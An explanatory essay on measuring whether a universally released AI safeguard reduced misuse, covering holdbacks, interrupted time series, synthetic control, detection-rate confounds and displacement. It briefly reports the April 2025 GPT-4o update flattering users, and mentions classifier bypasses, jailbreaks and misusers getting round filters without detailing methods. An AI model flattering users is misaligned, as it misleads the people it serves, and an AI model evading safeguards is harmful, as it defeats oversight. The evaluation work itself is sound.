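# Estimating whether a model update reduced real-world misuse when every user received it at once

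## Why the effect of a universal safeguard is hard to see

AI companies regularly introduce safeguards, which are changes to a model, filter or product rule meant to reduce misuse. For example, they train a model to refuse certain requests, put a filter in front of it, or withdraw a feature from some kinds of account. Most safeguards reach every user on the same day or within a few days. If reports of misuse fall by a fifth over the following month, it is hard to tell whether the safeguard caused the fall.

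A drop in misuse after a universal update doesn't by itself show that the update caused it. Microsoft's *A/B Testing and Covid-19* describes the same problem in an ordinary product. A team releases a feature, and a core measure of user engagement falls for weeks, while the users, the world and other parts of the product also change. In Microsoft's example, the team had released the feature through an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old version or the new one. The test started in early March 2020, as the pandemic began to disrupt people's routines. Engagement fell just as fast among people who still had the old version, so the feature wasn't the cause.

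The users with the old version gave the team an estimate of the counterfactual, which is what the misuse series would have been had the safeguard not shipped. The safeguard's effect is the observed series minus the counterfactual one, but nobody can observe both for the same users at the same time. Random assignment gets around this problem because, on average, the two groups contain the same share of fraudsters and new accounts and are exposed to the same news and police operations. Any difference in misuse between them is the safeguard's effect plus chance variation, which statisticians can put bounds on.

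When everyone gets the safeguard at once, there is no group without it to compare against, so an analyst has to estimate what would have happened without it in some other way. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (2023), an encyclopedia entry, recommends "less trustworthy methods", including observational studies, when an experiment is not possible. Two such methods are interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward, and synthetic control, which combines unaffected series into a stand-in for the affected one.

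### Why companies ship to everyone

The most obvious reason to give every user a safeguard at once is a duty to protect all users and the people they might harm. A company that believes a filter stops people from making sexual images of children would struggle to justify leaving it off for a random tenth of accounts to measure what those users do without it. This argument against a trial is weaker when the company doesn't know whether the safeguard works or when the safeguard blocks a lot of legitimate activity, which are also the cases where a trial would be most informative.

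Attackers may also look for the unprotected group, and a study of car theft measured a shift of this kind. Ford introduced Lojack, a device that helps recover stolen vehicles, in a number of new models in some Mexican states but not others. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) found that theft risk fell by 48% for the equipped cars in the covered states. But for every 100 thefts the device prevented among those cars, about 18 more hit the same models in states without Lojack. If the two groups were the same size, a simple comparison between them would show a gap of 118 thefts, when the net reduction was 82.

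A comparison can also miss a safeguard's real benefit. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, by the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt, studied Lojack where thieves couldn't tell which cars had it. Installing the device did not make an individual car less likely to be stolen, but its presence was associated with a sharp fall in auto theft in central cities. An experiment comparing cars with and without Lojack on the same street would have missed the entire benefit.

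Most AI safeguards seem closer to the visible kind, since users easily notice a refusal. In a trial, someone with a dozen accounts could soon work out which ones were in the unprotected group and sell access to them. A hidden safeguard, such as quiet monitoring that leads to a ban weeks later, might deter people in both groups and so look ineffective.

Contact between treated and control users can distort an experiment's results even when nobody is trying to evade anything. Randomised experiments assume that one user's treatment doesn't affect another user's outcome. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains how this assumption can fail on a video platform whose recommender learns from everyone's viewing. What treated users watch can change what control users see, which shrinks the measured difference between them. The paper gives reasons to think this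 effect was limited in its own experiment, including that only 10% of users got the treatment. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) describes the same downward bias on the video app Kuaishou, where treated users share videos with control users, and proposes randomising whole clusters of connected users instead. That seems harder to do for AI misuse, because people who trade jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) may not be connected on the product itself, and the victim of a deepfake may not have an account.

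Experiments are still possible. Companies can release an update in stages or keep a holdback, which Spotify's *What is a Holdback?* defines as a subset of users who stay on the old version after everyone else has moved. AI companies already have the tools to do this. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company A/B tests model updates on a small number of users before launch. It did so before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The testers seemed to like the model, and OpenAI launched it, but the model turned out to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI had a randomised comparison but hadn't used it to measure this behaviour.

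A holdback may also be too small to reveal a safeguard's effect. Suppose a product has 10 million users, and one in 10,000 commits some kind of misuse in a given month. A 1% holdback would contain 100,000 people and yield about 10 cases. If the safeguard cuts misuse by 30%, a protected group of the same size would yield about 7, but chance alone moves a count of 10 by about 3 in either direction. With a billion users, the same holdback would yield about 1,000 cases against 700, a gap much larger than chance would explain. The largest companies could therefore run informative trials of safeguards against fairly common and less severe misuse. For rare and catastrophic misuse, there are too few cases, and the ethical objection is strongest.

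### One release, several changes

Safeguards also tend to launch alongside other changes. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with new classifiers, separate AI systems that screened for requests related to cybersecurity, to biology and chemistry, or to distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor). When a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 was also more capable than any model the company had previously made generally available. At launch, Anthropic introduced a rule that it would keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that stretch over many requests. Subscribers got the model at no extra cost for a limited period, and the company expected demand to be "very high,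 and difficult to predict".

Several changes at that launch would affect a weekly count of cyber misuse on Anthropic's products. A stronger model is more useful to attackers, which raises the count, while the classifiers lower it. New users also raise it, and the retained traffic lets staff find more of the misuse that occurs. Because all of these effects start on the same date, no amount of data on the total can show how much each one contributed. Researchers call this a compound intervention. Microsoft makes the same point about features that ship together and advises running a separate A/B test for each.

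The safeguard also changed after launch. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative" at first and expected fewer harmless requests to fall back to Opus 4.8 over time. On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to the model. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the model's return on 1 July with an additional classifier, which blocked a bypass that Amazon researchers had found but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. A study of the original safeguard would therefore have only about three days of post-launch data.

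A more basic difficulty is that "without the safeguard" could mean either the same model without the classifiers or no Fable 5 at all. Anthropic had said earlier that broader access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, so a general release without them was probably never an option. Fable 5 was not available in May, so a time series running from May into June estimates the combined effect of the model and its classifiers. It does not isolate the effect of adding the classifiers to the model, which could be large and beneficial even in a month when misuse rose.

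Smaller updates have the same problem. OpenAI's April 2025 update combined changes to how the model used user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. If so, testing each change separately would not have shown their combined effect.

### Where the records come from

Even if a safeguard shipped without other changes, its effect would be hard to measure because nobody counts misuse directly. Researchers rely on incident databases, reports from users or companies, and platforms' moderation logs, and each kind of record is produced differently.

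The best-known incident databases are the AI Incident Database (AIID), a nonprofit project, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Both draw mainly on news. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how each collects entries. The AIID relies on contributors, most of whom come across an article and submit it, and on human editors who decide what counts as an incident. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named people. The AIM uses language models to sort clusters of articles from a news platform. At the time of the study, the AIID held 1,460 incidents and the AIM held 14,530 incidents and hazards.

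An event appears in either only if someone notices the harm, recognises that AI played a part and records it, and usually only if a journalist also thinks it worth a story. This process heavily favours some events. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies and organisations. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that they favour acute and legally visible events over slow harms such as growing dependency. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) still finds the AIID useful for studying how companies and lawmakers respond to failures, but accepts that sampling bias heavily affects its statistics.

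A constant reporting bias would do little damage to a before-and-after comparison, but news attention changes all the time. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), AIID editor Daniel Atherton says that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also points to an opposite drift, in which a given incident attracts less coverage once AI becomes routine, and suggests that this growing underreporting is the larger effect. Measuring shares of coverage, as OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* does, doesn't remove the problem, since a theme's share can fall simply because journalists turn to something else.

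Incident records can also have unclear dates and inconsistent units. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes incidents with no clear start or end, and harms so repetitive that editors must choose between one entry and thousands. That choice can affect the count more than anything else does. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for chatbot conversations that encouraged suicide or self-harm among US users, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, and almost all of the increase came from two entries that described broad patterns, one of them an OpenAI statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. Judged by these estimates, a safeguard released on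 1 January 2025 would have seemed to make the harm much worse.

News-based entries also rarely identify the model, which makes it hard to tell from them what one company's update did. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, writes that outside observers generally can't tell which AI model a harmful system uses, and Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer.

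Reports from users and companies are more closely tied to the product. A user report exists because a person noticed something, found the right form and thought it worth the effort, so moving the report button can change the count. Company reports depend on law and policy. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require certain developers to report serious incidents to authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues note that neither law requires publication, and SB 53 covers only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events. US companies also report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) through its CyberTipline. Some AI companies publish figures on accounts they have banned. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* used such disclosures in an index of AI incidents and warned that the companies' detection and reporting criteria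 may change over time. Deliberate misuse is the hardest to capture because attackers try to avoid notice and most failed attempts go unreported.

Moderation logs are the most detailed source, and usually only the company can see them. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* describes how automated classifiers screen what users ask and what the model produces. A user whose requests a filter repeatedly blocks may get a high-risk flag, then a warning, reduced access or a ban. Each step leaves a record. But the classifier is often both the safeguard and the tool for measuring misuse. When Anthropic added its July classifier to Fable 5, the number of flagged requests could rise even if users were trying to do the same things as before. If the company later narrows the classifier to spare harmless requests, flags will fall, but that won't be evidence of less misuse.

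### What a recorded count contains

A simple identity separates these influences:

**recorded misuse = users × misuse per user × detection rate**

The detection rate is the share of actual misuse that someone notices and records. Mengesha and colleagues split incident counts in general into the same three factors, with exposure to AI systems in place of users. The identity assumes that every record is a genuine case. If a classifier also flags harmless requests, as Fable 5's did by design, the recorded count includes those false alarms as well.

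Suppose a product has a million users and 1,000 acts of misuse a month, of which the company detects and records 40%, or 400. An update then adds a safeguard that cuts true misuse by 30%, to 700, but also improves monitoring, which raises the detection rate to 60%. The company now records 420 acts, 5% more than before, so the safeguard appears to have failed slightly even though it worked well. The table adds two variations on this example.

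| Situation | Users | True misuse | Detection rate | Recorded misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| Misuse per user falls 30%, detection improves | 1,000,000 | 700 | 60% | 420 (+5%) |
| Misuse unchanged, detection worsens | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 28% | 280 (−30%) |
| Misuse per user falls 30%, users grow 25% | 1,250,000 | 875 | 40% | 350 (−12.5%) |

The three factors multiply, so their proportional changes do too: 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05. A rise in detection from 40% to about 57% would be enough to hide the 30% fall completely. A company could also report a large reduction in misuse when it had only detected less of it.

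User numbers are the easier factor for the company to correct for, since it knows them. The correction can matter a great deal, because the number of harmful responses can rise while their rate falls. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that roughly 2.4 million US chatbot conversations contained harmful responses about suicide or self-harm in 2024, and 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, the conversations in which users sought support on those subjects grew from about 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from about 60% to a third. These figures are rough because they apply ChatGPT data to every chatbot.

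Changes in detection are harder to account for. If the detection rate stayed at 40%, it would cancel out of the comparison, and the records would show the 30% fall. But detection is especially likely to change when a safeguard is released, because the same update may include new classifiers and monitoring. One fix is to run the same classifier over conversations from before and after the release, which requires access to the old conversations. Anthropic says that, for privacy reasons, it will delete retained Fable 5 traffic after 30 days in almost all cases, so a better classifier that became available in September could not be used to rescore most of the launch traffic.

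### Which effect to estimate

Even if an analyst solved these problems, "misuse" could still refer to several different quantities. The analyst has to specify which one the study is trying to estimate, known as the estimand.

Misuse on the product is the narrowest definition of real-world misuse, and the one a company's logs measure best. The estimate still depends on whether "the product" means one model or all of the company's models. When Fable 5's classifiers catch a cybersecurity request, it goes to Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, so misuse of Fable 5 could fall while some of it continues there.

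Measuring misuse across all products accounts for displacement, where people blocked on one product move to another. After the Amazon report, Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software vulnerabilities. Blocking that behaviour on Fable 5 might therefore greatly reduce misuse there but barely reduce misuse overall. In the Mexican car-theft figures, for every 100 thefts the device prevented among protected cars, total thefts fell by 82. Displacement could be much greater for AI tools, because switching to another chatbot is easier than driving to another state, but no single company has the data to check.

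Most people ultimately care about harm to victims, which may not rise or fall with either count. The Amazon bypass was a real gap in the safeguard, but by Anthropic's account it exposed only routine defensive work. Conversely, a safeguard might drive away nine casual misusers out of ten and leave the skilled one who does most of the damage. Measuring harm requires data on victims from surveys, police records or hospitals. Mengesha and colleagues recommend prevalence surveys for harms that have become widespread, such as non-consensual sexual deepfakes, and for those too private for people to report. Data on victims seldom show which product the offender used. Drawing conclusions about victims from one platform's logs therefore requires assuming that few misusers moved elsewhere and that those who stayed did no more damage than before.

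## How interrupted time series and synthetic control work

Without a control group, an analyst has to estimate how much misuse would have occurred had the model not been updated. An interrupted time series bases this estimate on the product's own past, while a synthetic control bases it on other series. Each method relies on a different assumption, and a safeguard may violate one without violating the other.

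### Extending the old trend

The usual form of interrupted time series is a segmented regression, which fits one straight line before the release and another after it:

**Y_t = β0 + β1·t + β2·D_t + β3·(t − T0)·D_t + ε_t**

Y_t is the misuse recorded in week t. β0 is the level at the start, and β1 is the weekly growth before the release. T0 is the release week, and D_t equals 0 before the release and 1 from then on. β2 is the sudden jump or drop at the release, β3 is the change in weekly growth, and ε_t is the noise in week t. Setting D_t to 0 gives the counterfactual, β0 + β1·t, so the estimated effect in any later week is β2 + β3·(t − T0).

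Suppose a product starts with 1,000 acts of misuse a week, and the count rises by 10 a week. A safeguard ships in week 20. On the old trend, that week's count would have been 1,200, but the company records 900, and from then on the count rises by 20 a week. Here β0 is 1,000, β1 is 10, β2 is −300 and β3 is 10. The safeguard prevents 300 acts in its first week and 200 in week 30. By week 50, the old trend and the actual count both reach 1,500, so the effect is zero.

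The estimated effect depends heavily on the length of the study. It averages −255 a week over the first ten weeks but only −5 over the first 60, because after week 50 the fitted line climbs above the old trend, which implies that the safeguard increased misuse. This is hard to believe, since a filter that everyone has learned to get round would normally do nothing. The climb past the old trend suggests that something else was pushing misuse up, or that a straight line was the wrong shape.

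The coefficients are also easy to misread. The tutorial *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) originally multiplied D_t by t instead of by t − T0. The fitted lines are the same, but β2 then measures the gap between them at week 0, long before the safeguard existed. In the example it would be −500, which a reader could easily mistake for the immediate drop. Lopez Bernal and colleagues fixed the equation in a corrigendum (2020).

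The tutorial recommends deciding what form the effect should take before looking at the outcome data. A filter that refuses requests should produce a drop in misuse on the first day, while monitoring that leads to bans should change the slope of the trend over several weeks. An analyst who tries a drop, a slope change and a few different delays, then reports whichever fits best, will sometimes mistake noise for an effect.

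Even if the analyst gets this right, the counterfactual depends on the shape of the old trend. Misuse would have risen from 1,000 to 1,200 acts a week in 20 weeks whether it grew by 10 acts a week or by about 0.9% a week. The straight line and the curve are never more than 5 acts apart during those weeks, so ordinary noise would hide the difference, but by week 50 they are 77 apart. An observed count of 1,500 acts in week 50 would mean that the safeguard has stopped working if the straight line is right, but that it still prevents 77 acts a week if the curve is right.

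*Let Time Tell* (Cho, 2026) addresses this problem for "universal treatments", events such as Supreme Court rulings that reach everyone at once. Segmented regression assumes one shape and calculates its margin of error as if that shape were correct. Cho's method uses Gaussian process regression, which allows for many smooth curves compatible with the earlier data and widens the margin as those curves spread apart. The method can't protect against a new cause that appears after the intervention. In Cho's study of handgun purchases following a ruling on gun rights, anxiety about gun restrictions after an election was one such cause.

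New causes become more likely as time passes, so Cho considers short windows after the intervention more credible. But people need time to find workarounds to AI safeguards, so the weeks when the old trend is the best guide come before much adaptation has happened.

### Noise, clusters and seasons

Misuse data are usually counts, which analysts often fit with a Poisson model. This model describes events that happen independently at some average rate, and it can include the number of users so that growth in the user base doesn't look like growth in misuse. The coefficients describe percentage changes. In the example, the fall from 1,200 to 900 is a ratio of 0.75, or a 25% reduction.

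In a Poisson model the variance equals the average, so a weekly count that averages 900 would typically vary by about 30 in either direction. But misuse records often aren't independent, because one person with a script and 50 accounts can generate hundreds of them in an afternoon. If clusters like this make the variance four times the average, the typical variation is 60. Statisticians call this over-dispersion, and an analyst who ignores it will report too narrow a margin of error.

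Neighbouring weeks also tend to resemble each other, a pattern called autocorrelation. A popular jailbreak may keep misuse high for a month, and those four high weeks are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. If the correlation between one week and the next is 0.5 and halves with each further week, 30 weeks of data estimate the average level about as precisely as 10 independent weeks would. Analysts can check the statistical model's errors for remaining autocorrelation and, if they find any, use a model that allows for it.

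Seasonality is one kind of dependence, and it can be mistaken for the effect of an update. A filter that ships just before the school holidays might seem to stop misuse by teenagers who would have logged off anyway. With several years of data, an analyst can estimate the usual effect of each calendar month or fit a smooth yearly cycle. Many AI models aren't on the market for that long, so the analyst has to estimate the seasonal pattern from older models or other products.

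Lopez Bernal and colleagues show how much such corrections matter with data on Italy's January 2005 ban on smoking in public places. The data covered 59 months, with 600 to 1,100 hospital admissions for acute coronary events in each. The basic model estimated that admissions fell by 11%, with a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 14%. Allowing for over-dispersion widened the interval to about 5% to 16%, and adjusting for the seasons barely changed the estimate. This case is close to ideal for the method because it has a clear start date, a fast-acting effect, large counts and years of routine records. Even so, Lopez Bernal and colleagues point out that Italian hospitals had been introducing a new diagnostic test for heart attacks since 2000, which could have changed how many cases they recorded.

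### What Connecticut's speeding crackdown showed

These corrections don't address the central assumption that the earlier pattern would have continued without the intervention. For a single series, this means that no other event and no unmeasured, changing influence affected the outcome at the time of the intervention, according to *Improving causal inference in interrupted time series analysis* (2026). People must also record the outcome the same way throughout.

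The design took shape in the 1960s, and one of its classic applications shows how demanding this assumption is. *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (Campbell and Ross, 1968) examined a policy that Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced on 23 December 1955. Every driver convicted of speeding would lose their licence for 30 days on a first offence and for longer after that. Deaths on the state's roads fell from 324 in 1955 to 284 in 1956, and the governor credited the programme with saving 40 lives.

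Campbell and Ross plotted the deaths from 1951 to 1959. The rise just before the crackdown was the largest change in the series, more than twice the size of the fall after it. Deaths had been exceptionally high in 1955, which was probably why the governor acted. But exceptionally bad years tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even without any intervention. This effect, called regression to the mean, can make a useless policy look effective if officials introduce it at a peak.

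The size of the false effect depends on how long a surge normally lasts. Suppose a product averages 1,000 acts of misuse a month, and half of any departure from the average carries over into the next month. After a month with 1,400 acts, the expected count for the following month is 1,200. A company that released a useless safeguard at the peak would, on average, see misuse fall by about 14%. A segmented regression can also overstate the safeguard's effect, because a surge in the last weeks before the release tilts the fitted line upwards and makes the counterfactual too high.

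To find out whether the crackdown had done anything more, Campbell and Ross added New York, New Jersey, Rhode Island and Massachusetts as comparison states. Death rates fell in all five states in 1956, and Rhode Island's fell by more than Connecticut's. Over the next three years, Rhode Island's rate rose while Connecticut's kept falling, and the gap between Connecticut and the comparison states as a group widened. Regression to the mean explains a fall in the first year but not a gap that keeps growing. The most powerful statistical test fell just short of significance at the conventional 5% level. Campbell and Ross concluded that there was a sustained decline but "no unequivocal proof" that the crackdown caused it, which seems right to me given only nine annual figures.

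Campbell and Ross also warned that a reform often arrives together with a change in record-keeping. When Prussia moved its suicide records from the local police to the national civil service, recorded suicides rose by 20% between 1882 and 1883. Campbell and Ross found no such change in record-keeping in Connecticut. An AI release that adds new monitoring along with a filter has the same problem.

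The estimate also depends on people not reacting before the official date. If a company announces a restriction a week ahead and people rush to use the feature while they can, use is unusually high in the last week before release and the drop looks too large. *Interrupted Time Series Analysis Of Count Data With Nuisance Interruptions* (2026) suggests dating the intervention from when someone first proposed it, and checking for an "effect" at a made-up earlier date. The paper also models unrelated interruptions that began before the intervention and may still be going on. For an AI product, one such interruption could be the launch of a much stronger model a month before the safeguard.

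A control series, such as the four neighbouring states, accounts for some of the coincident events. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, give another example, in which traffic deaths changed after new driving laws in San Diego and Arizona but not in El Paso, where the law stayed the same. The analyst subtracts the change in the control series from the change in the treated one. A good control must respond to the same outside events as the treated series but not to the intervention (*Identification multiplicity across study designs*, 2026).

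For a safeguard against cyber misuse, the control could be spam on the same product, since both would rise if the product gained users. To remove more outside influences, the analyst could measure the change in cyber misuse relative to spam on this product, then subtract the same relative change on an untreated product. This triple difference cancels the effects of events that change cyber misuse and spam equally on one product, and of events that change cyber misuse equally on both products. It doesn't cancel the effect of a new detector that looks only for cyber misuse and runs only on the treated product.

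### Building a stand-in from other series

Campbell and Ross chose their comparison states by judgement. Synthetic control makes the choice with a formula. The analyst starts with a donor pool of J unaffected series and gives each one a weight:

**estimated effect in period t = Y_t − (w_1·Y_1t + w_2·Y_2t + … + w_J·Y_Jt)**

Here Y_t is the treated series and Y_1t to Y_Jt are the donors. The weights can't be negative and must sum to one. A computer picks the weights that make the weighted average of the donors match the treated series as closely as possible before the intervention. It often matches other characteristics that predict the outcome as well. Applying the same weights to the donors after the intervention gives the counterfactual.

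Suppose a product records 100, 110 and 120 incidents in the three periods before a safeguard is released, while donor A records 80, 90 and 100 and donor B records 140, 150 and 160. Weights of 2/3 on A and 1/3 on B reproduce the product's counts exactly. After the release, A records 110 incidents and B records 170, so the same weights give a prediction of 130 for the product without the safeguard. The product actually records 91, so the estimated effect is −39 incidents.

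| Period | Treated product | Donor A | Donor B | Blend (2/3 A + 1/3 B) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, 1 | 100 | 80 | 140 | 100 | 0 |
| Before, 2 | 110 | 90 | 150 | 110 | 0 |
| Before, 3 | 120 | 100 | 160 | 120 | 0 |
| After the safeguard | 91 | 110 | 170 | 130 | −39 |
| After, if 15 incidents moved to A | 91 | 125 | 170 | 140 | −49 |

The restrictions on the weights keep the counterfactual within the range of the donors. If the treated product had started with 200 incidents, no blend of A and B could have matched it. This is a problem for the largest chatbot on the market, which may have more misuse than any possible donor. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, suggests that analysts can sometimes solve this by comparing growth rates or changes instead of levels. If there is still no good match, he advises against using the conventional method.

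Abadie's running example is the effect of German reunification in 1990 on income per person in West Germany. The synthetic control for West Germany was 42% Austria, 22% the United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% the Netherlands. The other eleven countries in the pool got zero weight. Because the list is short, anyone who knows the countries can judge whether the comparison makes sense. That is harder with a regression that puts some weight, possibly negative, on nearly every country.

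A close match before the intervention is necessary but can be misleading. Three periods, as in the worked example, are far too few. With 30 donors, the computer will often find a blend that matches those three periods by luck and stops matching afterwards. A match is less likely to be luck if it stays close throughout a long record. But very old data can also mislead if the relationship between the series has changed, as it may have for an AI product that has gone through four models in a year.

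The identifying assumption is that the blend would have kept tracking the treated series if the safeguard hadn't shipped. This is weaker than the assumption behind a single interrupted time series in that new events don't bias the estimate if they move the treated series and the blend equally. However, the safeguard must not affect the donors, the donors must not adopt similar safeguards, and neither the treated series nor the donors can have a large shock that the other doesn't share. Anticipation is still a problem, and Abadie's remedy is to set the intervention's start date earlier. Because the weights use only data from before the intervention, a company could publish them before release to prevent anyone from adjusting them later to get a better result.

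### How large a gap could arise by chance

Analysts usually judge a synthetic control by a placebo test. They pretend that each donor in turn received the intervention, build a blend for it from the other series, and measure the gap between the donor and its blend. Some donors are hard to match before the intervention, so Abadie recommends dividing the size of the gap after it by the size before. The p-value is the share of all J + 1 series, including the treated one, whose ratio is at least as large as the treated series'.

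With J donors, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(J + 1), which occurs when the treated series has the largest ratio. For the two donors in the example, that is 1/3. With five rival chatbots it is 1/6, or about 17%, even if the safeguard eliminated misuse completely. An analyst needs at least 19 donors to reach 5%, and there may not be 19 AI products with comparable misuse data.

This p-value has its usual meaning only if every series was equally likely to receive the intervention. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) develops a version that leaves out two series at a time, under the same assumption. Companies put safeguards where misuse is bad or rising, not at random, so a product with a safeguard is more likely than its donors to be at a temporary peak. The placebo test doesn't correct for that.

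Analysts can also run placebos in time. When Abadie moved German reunification back to 1980 in the data, the blend still followed West Germany closely until about 1990, when the gap opened. It also helps to drop each important donor in turn. If the estimate changes sharply without one product, the analyst should find out whether that product had a scandal or a new filter of its own.

### Combining the two methods

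A Bayesian structural time-series model uses both the product's own history and a set of control series. It treats the outcome as the sum of a slowly shifting trend, a seasonal pattern, a weighted combination of controls, and noise. Unlike synthetic control weights, the weights here can be negative and needn't sum to one. The model assumes at the start that many controls are probably irrelevant, and it averages over possible combinations of controls instead of choosing one. It then simulates thousands of paths the outcome might have taken without the update. The spread of those paths gives the margin of error, which widens over time.

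In *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models* (2015), Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues tested this approach on a six-week advertising campaign that Google had randomly assigned to 95 of 190 US market areas. The experimental estimate was a gain of 84,700 clicks. With the untreated areas as controls, the model estimated 88,400. With only the volume of Google searches related to the advertiser's industry as a control, it estimated 85,900, a gain of 21% with an interval of 12% to 30%. It estimated no significant effect in the areas without the campaign.

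This result is encouraging because it shows that a good control series can nearly replace a randomised group. But measuring clicks was much easier than measuring misuse. Google counted the clicks in the same way throughout, nobody was trying to hide them, and because areas were assigned at random, the campaign wasn't aimed at those at a temporary peak or trough.

The method also misses small effects. In simulations with six months of data after the intervention, it failed to detect a 1% change about 90% of the time but usually detected a 25% change. Before launch, a company can estimate the smallest effect it could detect by running the analysis as if a safeguard had launched on some past date and checking the margin of error. If the margin is 20% and the company hopes for a 10% reduction, the study probably isn't worth doing in that form.

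### Why other AI products make doubtful donors

Brodersen and colleagues assume, as Abadie does, that the intervention doesn't affect the controls. Displacement to a control breaks this assumption and makes the estimated reduction too large. In the worked example, suppose that 15 of the 39 incidents the safeguard removed moved to donor A, raising its count to 125. The blend rises to 140, and the estimated effect becomes −49. The true reduction on the treated product is still 39, and the net reduction across all three products is only 24.

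Wei (2026), in *Learning about Treatment Effects in Panels under Unknown Interference*, gives the general rule. If the blend would otherwise have matched perfectly, then:

**estimated gap = effect on the treated series − weighted average of the effects on the donors**

In the example this is −39 − (2/3 × 15) = −49. The error can also go the other way. If A's owner copied the safeguard and A's incidents fell by 15, to 95, the blend would predict 120 and the estimate would be only −29.

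Trying different weights doesn't solve the problem, because if 10 incidents moved to every donor, every blend would be 10 too high and all of them would give the same wrong answer. Wei therefore calculates the range of effects consistent with the data and with stated limits on the spillovers. An earlier study had estimated that an Arizona law on employment checks reduced the outcome by 1.5 percentage points. When Wei allowed for substantial spillovers to other states, the range included both that estimate and zero.

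Other AI products have nearly every version of this problem when used as comparisons. Misusers can easily switch between them. Companies also respond to the same laws and scandals, so rivals may tighten their filters in the same month. Each product has its own launches and its own definition of misuse, and an outside analyst may not know when a launch happened or a definition changed.

One solution is to remove the donors that misusers are most likely to move to. *Bayesian Donor Set Selection in Synthetic Controls* (2026) notes that spillovers often reach only some of the donors, and proposes a way to estimate which donors to include. But misusers are most likely to move to the most similar products, which are also the best matches. Geographic controls have the same problem. *Bayesian shrinkage priors for penalized synthetic control estimators* (2025) cites Philadelphia's tax on sweetened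 drinks, after which purchases fell in the city and rose in neighbouring areas, probably because people crossed the boundary to shop. Those areas would otherwise have been natural controls.

Series such as search volumes or ordinary use of the same product may be better controls, because they follow general interest in AI but misusers can't move to them. However, they don't reflect events that affect only misuse, such as a police operation against a fraud ring. Another option is an exposure design, which compares groups that the same release affected to different degrees.

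### Adaptation is part of the effect

People who run into a safeguard reword their prompts, open new accounts or switch to another tool. These reactions are part of the safeguard's effect, so the analyst shouldn't remove them as contamination. The same applies to any other change in behavior that wouldn't have happened without the safeguard.

In the first example, the effect shrank from −300 to zero over 30 weeks. If that happened because people learned to get round the filter, both numbers are correct, and the safeguard worked for a while and then stopped. An analyst who excluded every account that used a workaround would be estimating the effect only on misusers who don't adapt. After Connecticut's crackdown, the share of licence suspensions that were for driving while already suspended rose from almost zero to between 4% and 6%, and Campbell and Ross thought that many more people were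 doing it undetected. An evaluation of the crackdown should include the deaths those drivers caused.

If the estimand is misuse on one product, displacement to other products matters only because it can change misuse in the donor series, which the update should not affect. If the estimand is total misuse, displacement is also part of the effect.

A surge in misuse that would have faded without the safeguard confounds the estimate. The product's own history is often the best evidence of whether it would have faded. If earlier spikes of the same size usually halved within a month with no new safeguard, only a faster or deeper fall is evidence of an effect. An analyst can also fit the trend or the weights to data from before the surge began, and check whether the reduction lasts much longer than a spike usually does.

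Bans and publicity that coincide with the update are harder to classify. Bans are part of the safeguard's effect if staff imposed them because the new classifier flagged the accounts, but not if the company happened to remove a fraud network that week after a police tip. Similarly, if the announcement scares people off, that is an effect of the release, although it is weak evidence of how well the filter works. News coverage of the scandal that led to the release would have deterred some people even without the release. Control series seldom help separate these causes, because the bans and publicity usually concern only the treated product. Internal records of why each account was banned would help much more.

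Attackers also innovate for reasons unrelated to the safeguard. A new jailbreak may raise misuse and hide the safeguard's benefit, while a free tool released elsewhere may draw misusers away and make the safeguard look more effective than it is. If the free tool reduces misuse of the donor products in the same proportion, a synthetic control fitted to growth rates can remove its effect, but a single interrupted time series can't. A jailbreak that works only on the treated product would bias both estimates.

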